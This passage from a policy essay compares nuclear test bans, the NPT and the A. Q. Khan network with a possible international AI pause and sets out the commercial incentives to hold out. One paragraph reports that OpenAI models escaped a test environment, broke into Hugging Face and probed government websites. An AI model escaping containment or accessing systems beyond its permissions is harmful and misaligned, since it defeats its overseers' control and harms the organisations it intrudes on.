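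At the end of August, the Soviet Union said it was resuming testing because of the French tests and the tension over Berlin. On 9 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added that any NATO member's test results went into a "common imperialist NATO pool". The American delegate, Charles Stelle, replied that France had not tested since Tsarapkin's threat, according to a chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

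Soviet preparations also suggest that the threat was not sincere. Jacobson and Stein report that experts thought the new series had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer, which would mean that work on it started before May. These dates don't entirely rule out French testing as a cause, because France had already tested three times by the end of 1960, but the Soviet Union had stronger reasons of its own.

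*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate dated 7 September and since published by the Office of the Historian, gives the Soviet Union's probable reasons for resuming tests. Soviet weapons designers had a growing list of things to test, the most urgent probably being defences against missiles. Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin, and milder displays of strength had failed. The estimate does not mention the French tests. It was written for American officials, not the public, so there was little need to protect France's reputation.

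Khrushchev had told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists and generals were pressing him to test a 100-megaton bomb. France's small early bombs did not create a need for one. McDonnell's account of what undermined the moratorium also focuses on the main parties, who could not agree on how to detect cheating, faced pressure at home to resume testing, and competed with each other for public opinion.

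France therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause. The excuse still helped Moscow shift some of the blame to the West, and Moscow could use it only because France was an American ally. The United States and Britain made their ties to France look closer that autumn when they abstained on a UN resolution asking states to treat Africa as a zone free of nuclear weapons. Jacobson and Stein explain that a vote in favour would have implicitly condemned the French tests in the Sahara.

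The Soviet Union also had a difficult ally, China. According to the intelligence estimate, China had almost certainly pressed Moscow not to agree to a test ban, and the moratorium had given Moscow an argument for refusing to help China build a bomb. Time's *Russia* reported that Soviet delegates in Geneva hinted privately that they did not want China to have the bomb.

An AI pause could face the same problem. If a company in an American-allied country kept training larger models, China could claim, truthfully or not, that American developers were getting the results. A Chinese government that already wanted to leave the pause could then publicly cite this as its reason.

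### Who gained when it ended

The moratorium ended almost at once after the Soviet Union broke it. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet tests in five days, and said in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) that the United States had "no other choice". Two days earlier, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to ban tests in the atmosphere without international inspection, but Khrushchev refused.

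The United States was not ready to match the Soviet series. It began a small set of underground tests on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 58 megatons, the largest ever. Before the moratorium collapsed, American officials had held back from full preparations because they expected the news to leak and look like a decision to resume testing, while the Soviet government could prepare in secret.

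The side that broke the moratorium therefore gained a lead of several months, at least in atmospheric testing. A member of an AI pause could try to gain a similar lead by keeping a team together, assembling the data and writing the code for a forbidden training run while still obeying the rules. Inspectors who watched only for the run would miss most of this work.

### The 1963 treaty and the two that refused it

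After the collapse, the Soviet Union insisted that France join the negotiations. A new disarmament conference opened in Geneva in March 1962 with a seat for France, but France never took it, according to an American diplomat's recollections published by ADST, an oral history organisation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went ahead without France and in August 1963 signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

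Neither France nor China has ever joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The clearest French statement on the subject came much later, in a report by Senator Guy Cabanel for the Senate's foreign affairs committee. Cabanel (1992), in *Adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires*, says that France need not feel bound by a treaty that had not stopped its three sponsors from testing underground. In July 1963, the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly, and called instead for the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

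Both governments also had a practical reason to refuse the treaty. Its three sponsors had already learned what they needed from hundreds of explosions, most of them in the atmosphere, while France and China were only starting. American officials had considered attacking China's programme before it tested its first bomb in October 1964. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France did so in 1968. According to the CEA, France carried out 46 atmospheric tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, all of which the treaty would have forbidden.

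Neither Washington nor Moscow withdrew from the 1963 treaty over the French or Chinese tests, whereas the moratorium had lasted only three years. The treaty restricted the superpowers less than the moratorium had. They could continue to develop weapons underground, so an outsider's progress did them little harm, and they were so far ahead that a few dozen French explosions could not change the balance between them. McDonnell finds more generally that rivals cooperate for longer when neither expects the other to gain an advantage from cooperating.

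Leaving members some permitted route to better systems could make a pause more tolerant of holdouts in the same way, but the pause would then do less to stop AI development. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. A pause with an equivalent of underground testing might similarly protect people from some of AI's side effects while the main danger kept growing.

France eventually complied with the treaty's main rule anyway. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from its tests in Polynesia. The court held the following year that France's public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere were legally binding. From 1975 France tested only underground. China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.

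### Objections to a treaty that favoured them

The NPT offered France and China far better terms than the 1963 treaty had. Both could have joined as nuclear-weapon states and gone on building bombs, but they refused.

Armand Bérard, the French representative at the United Nations, explained his government's position to the General Assembly on 12 June 1968. In Cabanel's summary, France thought that the only urgent task was to get rid of nuclear weapons, and that the NPT instead discriminated against countries without them and approved the monopoly of those that had them. France would not sign the treaty but would in future behave as its members did.

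Since France belonged to the favoured group, this complaint makes more sense as an objection to how Washington and Moscow had made the treaty. McDonnell traces the NPT to a private agreement they reached between 1964 and 1966. The United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to the bomb, and both countries then supported a treaty against further spread. French governments had long resented arrangements of this kind. Diploweb's *France and disarmament from one century to another* lists criticism of the "American-Soviet duopoly" as a recurring theme of French disarmament policy.

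China made the same charge in harsher language, calling the NPT a plot by the two superpowers to keep their monopoly. The government in Beijing had even less reason than France to feel consulted, because the government in Taipei held China's UN seat until 1971.

Equal terms might therefore not prevent complaints about an AI pause. A cap on training compute would set the same limit for every country, but countries that were behind would notice who had chosen the limit and that the leaders kept the models they had already trained. A pause that the United States and China drafted in private would invite the French objection from almost every other government, including those that stood to gain from it. China would then face the complaint it made in the 1960s and has made again about today's chip controls.

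France also kept its objection after it decided to join. In June 1991, President François Mitterrand announced that France would sign the NPT. A month later, at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in London, he opposed a G7 working group on arms sales and non-proliferation. He said the G7 was not meant to be the world's "directoire", or governing board, and wanted the United Nations to handle the matter.

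### How well the outsiders kept the rules

France acted on Bérard's promise, but slowly. In May 1975 it set up a committee of ministries to examine large nuclear exports. The following year, after planned sales to South Africa and Pakistan had drawn international attention, it created a council under the president to control nuclear exports. In October 1976 that council declared that France would not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons through commercial competition. A notice to French exporters in 1977 listed the sensitive items and the procedures for selling them.

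France also worked with the other main exporters in the London Club, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while it was still outside the NPT. This shows that a state can help enforce an agreement it rejects. An AI holdout might likewise refuse a cap on its own training runs but agree not to sell chips to anyone else, which would stop its refusal from leading to others.

France would not accept one important rule that the United States wanted, under which exporters could sell sensitive nuclear goods only to countries that placed all their nuclear facilities under inspection, including any they had built without help. France preferred to judge each sale separately. According to Cabanel, it feared that strict conditions would push developing countries to trade with one another or with China, or to build their own plants for making bomb material, which nobody could inspect. This concern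 had some merit, though the policy also helped French sales. France did not accept the rule until September 1991, after which it could no longer make new sensitive sales to India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba or Israel.

China's record was worse. In the 1980s it agreed to supply a research reactor to Algeria, which had not joined the NPT. French senators were still worried about the reactor when they discussed Cabanel's report in April 1992. American officials also concluded that China had given Pakistan the design of a bomb. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the NPT, a Chinese state company still sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges.

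The difference between France and China shows how little an informal promise guarantees. France had announced a standard that other countries could hold it to, but it still took seven years and two awkward sales for France to build proper controls. If a government refused to join an AI pause but promised to respect it, other countries would want to see what it had told its own companies to do.

### Why both joined in 1992

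Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991 that France would join the NPT. South Africa joined on 10 July, and China said in August that it would join too. China joined in March 1992, and France joined that August.

The end of the Cold War is the best general explanation. France had used its policy to keep its distance from two rival blocs, and by 1991 one of them was falling apart. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the French argument had lost much of its meaning and that Mitterrand wanted to help shape the new order. It quoted Claire Tréan of Le Monde, who wrote that the decision would put "no new constraint on France" but should make French statements about disarmament more credible.

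The explanation depends on how little joining required of France. It could keep its weapons, and Cabanel writes that it did not have to change its domestic regulations. But joining would have required almost as little in 1968, so this alone can't explain why France waited, and the political benefits must have grown.

The Gulf War was part of the reason, since Mitterrand announced the decision as part of a wider post-war arms control plan. Iraq's secret weapons programme probably influenced the timing less than people often suppose, because inspectors uncovered most of it after the announcement on 3 June. The discoveries may have mattered more in September, when France accepted the rule requiring inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities. By then, Iraq had shown what a country could hide from inspectors who saw only the sites it declared.

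South Africa's accession came too late to influence France's announcement, but it may have influenced China's. Export scandals also help explain China's decision more than France's. The French scandals dated from the 1970s and had led to the export controls, while China's export of a reactor to Algeria became public in 1991, a few months before Beijing's announcement. By August of that year, China was about to become the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. That would have been uncomfortable, because China was trying to repair its standing abroad after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This account of China's motives is inferred from the dates, since its internal discussions are not public.

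Both governments also knew that NPT members would meet in 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. France had sent an observer to the 1990 review conference, where Mexico and other non-aligned states said that an extension should depend on a complete ban on nuclear tests. A country that wanted to protect its right to test had a reason to take part as a full member. Cabanel expected testing to dominate the 1995 conference and thought the extension essential, but he describes Mitterrand's decision to join as mainly political and does not say that the conference determined it.

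No single event forced either country to join. They most likely joined because membership became more politically valuable while still requiring them to give up almost nothing. Joining an AI pause would probably require a government to give up more, because it would have to stop work it wanted to continue.

### What joining changed, and what it came too late to change

France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states and kept their arsenals. A British minister told Parliament in June 1991 that France would take part in disarmament only once the conditions it had set in 1983 were met (Hansard, 1991). These included large cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals and a better balance of conventional forces in Europe.

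Mitterrand suspended French tests in 1992. But in June 1995, a month after NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely, President Jacques Chirac announced a new series. The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?* reported that he planned eight tests to ensure the safety of the arsenal. China continued testing until 1996. France still had 290 warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

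France and China's accession was nevertheless a success for the NPT, because the treaty aims to stop weapons from spreading to more countries. Two important suppliers had accepted its export rules, and the countries still outside no longer had two major powers among them. Robichaud concludes from the wider history that weak early rules can grow stronger, which he finds encouraging for AI. He estimates that the nuclear regime took three decades to strengthen.

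France joined the NPT 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. A delay that long would be too long for a pause meant to prevent superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor after the United States and China to catch up in a couple of years, and a holdout might build superintelligence before joining. A late joiner would still be useful to a pause meant to gain time for safety research, provided it had not yet gone far beyond the limit.

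Generous treatment of late joiners could also encourage countries to delay, because a government that expected to keep whatever it had built would have a reason to finish building first. The NPT reduced this problem by setting its cutoff date in the past, so that India gained no right to join as a nuclear-weapon state by testing in 1974. A pause could likewise require late joiners to delete any model trained above the limit after a fixed date. Checking that they had done so would be much harder than checking that South Africa had given up its bombs. Inspectors could compare the uranium South Africa had produced with the uranium it still held, but a country that deleted a model could keep a copy on a few hard drives.

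## What a holdout earns: the commercial value of AI compared with nuclear weapons

France and China had little money at stake, apart from some nuclear exports, when they decided whether to join the NPT. Only governments want nuclear weapons, and those that build them almost never want to sell them. India, Israel and Pakistan gained security and prestige from their bombs but no revenue, and India lost access to many foreign reactors and much foreign fuel. A company that kept building frontier AI during a pause could hope to sell it to millions of customers.

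### How the NPT separated bombs from business

A country doesn't need a bomb to generate electricity, so the NPT could forbid most members from having weapons and still let them have reactors. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) traces the promise to share peaceful technology to people who believed that even a small arsenal could deter an enemy, but that every country would be better off without one. On that view, a country that gave up the bomb lost something useful, so it made sense to offer it something in return.

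Peaceful nuclear explosions did not fit this separation. In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas. But the same devices could be used as weapons, so the treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon members from having any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to compensate countries that agreed not to build nuclear explosives. In the text published by UNODA, members must make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to countries without nuclear weapons, at a charge that is "as low as possible" and excludes research and development. The IAEA drew up guidelines for observing the explosions, but no country received one under the article, because fallout was a serious problem and conventional methods were usually good enough. India, which was outside the treaty,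 called its 1974 explosion peaceful.

Article V offered countries the benefits of nuclear explosions without possession of the device. AI companies already sell much of their work in a similar way, since customers send requests over the internet and never possess the model. A pause could include a similar promise that members that gave up frontier training could use existing models for little more than the cost of running them. Unlike nuclear excavation, this service already has many buyers.

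### What AI companies earn

The best figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of part-year accounts, so the first-half figure is probably unaudited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that its contents are incomplete and may change. The company reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

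OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it has not published accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. It also reports that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months. Earlier reports had put it near $70 billion. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes the lower number partly to different accounting.

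PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports, again citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter despite its high revenue. The same article says that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year.

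Investors are betting on much larger sales. Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record by deal size, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business performs, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* equates to nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports a total of up to $807 billion, including contracts Anthropic could cancel. The ratings agency Moody's counts $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the five largest cloud and data-centre companies, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three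 numbers* (2026).

### Existing models, better models and being first

A country can profit from AI by using existing models, by improving them, or by being first to an advance so large that rivals can't catch up. Most proposals for a pause leave existing models in use, so a country that joined would keep the income from them and lose only the gains from better models and the chance to be first.

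Anthropic's accounts show that more than 80 percent of its recent revenue came from models no more than six months old, as Azhar (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. This figure reflects how quickly one model replaces another, but it is weak evidence of what customers would pay for today's models if the replacements stopped coming. Customers usually move to the newest model available, even if they would have been happy to go on paying for the old one. If every developer stopped at once, they would have nothing newer to move to.

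A pause would probably hurt developers more than their customers. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Under a cap, the open models would soon catch up, and developers could no longer charge much extra for the best model.

That premium is large today. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Even if Anthropic had handled all the remaining traffic, its customers would have paid nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else did on average. A pause could eliminate much of this difference while businesses kept using AI as before at lower prices.

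Being first in AI has value beyond what companies earn from it. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that governments increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and fear that a rival has not really stopped developing it. A government that fears this might stay out of a pause even if it lost money by doing so, much as India accepted exclusion from nuclear trade.

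### A worked example

Suppose a country is deciding whether to join a pause, and its one large AI company sells $10 billion of services a year. The following assumptions are invented to show how the calculation works:

- If the country joins, the company's sales stay at $10 billion.
- If it stays out, coalition members ban the company's services. They currently buy 60 percent of them, so $4 billion of sales remain.
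- The company goes on improving its models while its rivals stand still, which triples demand in the remaining markets to $12 billion.
- It has just enough chips for $10 billion of sales. Under an embargo it can't buy more, and a fifth of them fail each year.

| Case | Demand after one year | Sales the chips can support | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban, but chips still available | $12 billion | No limit | $12 billion |
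| Import ban and chip embargo | $12 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| The same, but members buy only 30 percent | $21 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Import ban and embargo, but each chip earns 50 percent more | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |

If chips are available, staying out pays as long as the company's sales in the remaining markets grow to more than two and a half times their old level. Under an effective embargo, the company can't serve extra customers, so the result depends mainly on how much it is assumed to earn from each chip. A 25 percent annual increase in earnings per chip would exactly make up for the chips that fail.

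That increase is quite possible. Yeni Şafak reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024, which would be hard to explain unless each chip now processed far more text. Competition has led companies to pass much of the saving on to customers, but a holdout whose rivals had stopped could keep more of it. The embargo would therefore be least effective against a company that was good at research.

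Other facts make staying out look worse. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A holdout that relied similarly on American clouds could lose sales even in other countries outside the coalition. Chips are scarce even without an embargo, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use some. The example also assumes that training the better models takes no chips away from serving customers.

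A government deciding whether to hold out would consider more than one company's sales. It might also value better AI for its own industries and army, and it would have to weigh these benefits against the loss of other trade and anything the coalition offered it for joining.

### Is AI more like drugs than weapons?

Some sceptics of an AI treaty compare AI with illegal drugs. Governments have spent enormous sums and imprisoned huge numbers of people to stop drugs, yet drugs still reach buyers, even inside prisons, because someone will always take the risk if the price is high enough. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many people feared a similar black market in nuclear weapons. It never developed, which the sceptics attribute mainly to a lack of buyers. Frontier AI would have plenty of buyers, so they expect that closing one source would only lead another to open.

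The usual reply is that a banned AI system would be hard to sell openly. Most of the money in frontier AI comes from businesses, which have lawyers and auditors and want a supplier that will still exist next year, whereas drug dealers sell small amounts to individuals for cash. Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. A large bank would be unlikely to run its software on a system its own government had outlawed, and the police could find any seller that advertised widely enough to reach other customers.

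This is a good reply where the buyer's country has joined the pause. It doesn't work for a holdout, whose companies could sell legally at home and in other countries outside the agreement. It is also weaker if the developer never sells access to the system. The developer could keep the model secret and use it to trade shares, break into computers or write ordinary software, whose buyers would not know how it was made.

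The drug comparison fits chips better than models. An H100 was worth about $30,000 in 2025 and is small enough to carry, which makes it worth smuggling. But a drug producer can make money from a small field or laboratory, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips in one place and the electricity to run them. Smuggling would mostly help people exceed a low cap, and building a rival to the largest companies that way would take much longer.

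### How a holdout's sales could weaken support elsewhere

Nobody got rich by building nuclear weapons as a private venture, although weapons laboratories and their contractors had an interest in continued work. AI companies and their investors could lose fortunes in a pause, and they can lobby both the governments that have joined it and those still deciding.

A single holdout would give companies inside the coalition a better argument for looser limits. MIRI already expects outsiders to undercut members on price, and a holdout could also offer a stronger model. Coalition companies would show their governments the contracts they had lost in countries outside the coalition and ask for a higher cap or an exemption. If one government agreed, companies elsewhere could ask for the same. The holdout could cause all this without breaking a rule or selling anything inside the coalition.

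Some developers say they would accept a slowdown, but their conditions would not be met if there were a holdout. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a detailed reading of the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He adds that the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company in that position could honestly support a universal pause but oppose one that a single serious competitor had refused to join.

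The lobby would include the companies whose help a chip embargo needs. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Micron and TSMC, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Observer points out that several of them could also gain if Anthropic's expansion increased demand for their chips and cloud services. A coalition would ask them to stop selling to outsiders while the halt reduced demand from members. TSMC's $500 million stake is small for a company of its size, so future chip orders probably matter more to it than the shares.

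Debt adds to the pressure, because developers would still owe money for data centres they ordered expecting growth. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives. A pause could cause the same problems, so banks and pension funds might join AI companies in asking for exemptions. This is a forecast based on financial interests, since there is no pause yet to lobby against.

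### What would show where the value lies

The clearest test of whether AI's commercial value comes more from deploying existing models or from building better ones would be a year in which no developer released a better model. If businesses kept finding new uses for the old models and spending kept rising, most of the value would lie in deployment. If spending levelled off, further frontier gains would look more important. Such a year would more or less be a pause, so for now the evidence has to come from smaller interruptions.

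Anthropic's growth is hard to interpret. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February 2026 to 4 percent in September, The Irish Times reports. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked some of Anthropic's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's, which would mean that revenue depends heavily on how a company's models compare with its rivals'. But the advantage of having better models than rivals disappears if all developers stop together. Seasonal demand and tighter corporate budgets may also have contributed to the slowdown.

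Spending by existing customers is more informative because it excludes growth from new ones. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900. The increase reflects both the extra time these customers had to find uses for AI and the better models they received. Separating the two effects would require figures for customers who stayed on the same model throughout.

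A forced withdrawal could also help show how much a pause would lose. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. If most customers moved to Anthropic's older models and spent about as much as before, that would suggest the older models were good enough for their work. If they stopped the work altogether, a government considering a pause would have to expect a much larger loss.

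## Private developers as holdouts, compared with A. Q. Khan's nuclear network

Companies with so much to lose in a pause might try to escape it whatever their governments decided. Only governments join treaties, so a company's legal status would depend on where it operated. A developer that trained a forbidden model would be breaking the law in a member country but would be part of the holdout in a country that had refused to join. A company can be a holdout in its own right only if the slowdown is a voluntary one among companies.

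The closest nuclear case is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold equipment for making bomb material to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan, a holdout, had never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid it to share nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* attributes part of Khan's success to this loophole. His three customers had all joined the treaty and were cheating on it.

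### How the network worked

In 1972 Khan took a job with a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms needed for reactor fuel and bombs. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Urenco's Dutch partner asked Khan in late 1974 to translate documents on two advanced German designs, and that he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Seven months later the prime minister gave him control of the country's enrichment work, and his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978.

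Khan bought many of his parts from Urenco's own suppliers. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many as Pakistan needed so he could sell the rest. Western intelligence agencies were watching his purchases but assumed they were all for Pakistan. Earlier, American officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, because they wanted to see what he would do next.

Khan's first big sale was to Iran. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Iran struggled to buy the parts and build its own centrifuges, and came back in 1993 for machines and components. Khan also approached Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap because Pakistan was an American ally. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000.

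Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's surplus. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how his associates divided the work among roughly half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, a South African company built the equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges, and a factory in Malaysia made aluminium components. The Malaysian owners seem not to have known what the parts were for. Shipments went through Dubai under false paperwork. The network also gave Libya a bomb design, apparently one that Pakistan had received from China.

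### The BBC China and Khan's confession

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. Sanger and Bonner of the New York Times reported that the CIA had infiltrated the Malaysian factory and that satellites tracked five containers of centrifuge parts from the factory to Dubai. There the network relabelled the cargo as used machinery and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China.

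On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials secretly removed the five containers. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) explains that the seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof that they could use without exposing their informants. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Even with informants inside the network, the officials at Taranto missed another container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported it.

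Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. A year later Pakistan had not prosecuted anyone or let outsiders interview Khan, although the IAEA could send him written questions.

### How much Pakistan's government knew

In his confession, Khan said there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from any government official. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, most foreign observers doubted this because Khan's laboratory had close ties to the army and its intelligence agencies. Pakistan's export rules also exempted agencies under the defence ministry, and military officers travelled with Khan to North Korea.

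The most detailed evidence concerns Iran. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb*, Hassan Abbas describes how Benazir Bhutto, then prime minister, learned of the nuclear cooperation with Iran by accident in 1989, when Iran's president asked her to reaffirm it. Pakistan's president and army chief claimed to know nothing about it. Abbas concludes that a few senior people tacitly backed Khan but that the army as an institution did not. The book's reviewer in the *London Review of Books* finds this distinction odd, since a deal that an army chief makes with a foreign power can hardly be a rogue operation. Khan later said that three army chiefs had known about the sales to North Korea. Two of them, Musharraf and Jehangir Karamat, denied it.

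It is most doubtful that Pakistan's government approved the sales to Libya, whose order Khan filled largely from private workshops abroad. Dawn reports that John Chipman, then head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, put Pakistan's complicity on a spectrum. Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorised and paid for, were at one end, and the sales to Libya were at the other. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could deny everything if Washington confronted them.

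Washington did not press the question very hard either. It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and against terrorism after September 2001. When reporters asked about Khan's pardon, a State Department spokesman said it was not for the United States to judge.

### Resolution 1540

Less than three months after the confession, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004). Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Chatham House counts three main obligations. States must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for such actors to make, own or trade in these weapons. They must also guard sensitive materials and control exports, including goods in transit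 to another country, as Khan's were in Dubai.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If Pakistan's government had lawfully authorised Khan's sales, the first two obligations would not have covered him. The resolution therefore deals with people a government fails to control, and is much weaker when the government has quietly approved what they do.

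### Developers that decline to slow down

An AI company that ignores a voluntary slowdown breaks no law and has no need for secrecy. "Pacing the Frontier" shows why many developers might ignore one. In this July 2026 statement, employees of leading companies asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they said that no company was in a position to do so alone.

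Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. If the comparison is right, companies would need penalties to make them stop. But some of the signatories may prefer to slow down as long as their rivals do too, and they would need only reliable evidence that the others had slowed.

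Some developers have briefly paused work on their own. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic announced in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies were responding to particular security problems and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. A pause meant to last years would be a much larger commitment.

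Anthropic once promised something closer to that. Its safety policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Meta may be one of the competitors that keep going. In September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His chief scientist had signed the July statement, so an employee's signature is not much of a guide to what the company will do. If Meta declined a voluntary slowdown and was close enough behind, Anthropic could also continue under its policy.

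A government could prevent private holdouts by making the slowdown compulsory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already do this with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors inside the companies would check that they complied.

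The suspension of Claude Fable 5 suggests that companies would obey. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, and access returned after several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders concerned the use of finished models, and the government might find it harder to supervise research inside a company. The Australian Institute of International Affairs draws a more pessimistic lesson, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. The government had shown that it could control one company, but the capability was still available from others.

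### Companies that move abroad

A developer that disliked its government's rules might try to leave, as Khan left the Netherlands. Khan could carry the most valuable things with him, and a government that wanted a bomb gave him a laboratory. An AI company could likewise move its researchers and copies of its models, but it would need a host country with enough chips and electricity to train new models.

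A developer's home government could make it difficult to move abroad. Most of an American company's chips are in data centres it could not take along, often owned by other companies, and Washington could refuse to license exports of replacements. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports new licensing rules for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A company that moved its headquarters abroad could lose that exception. Under MIRI's draft treaty, researchers who left to continue forbidden work would also risk arrest.

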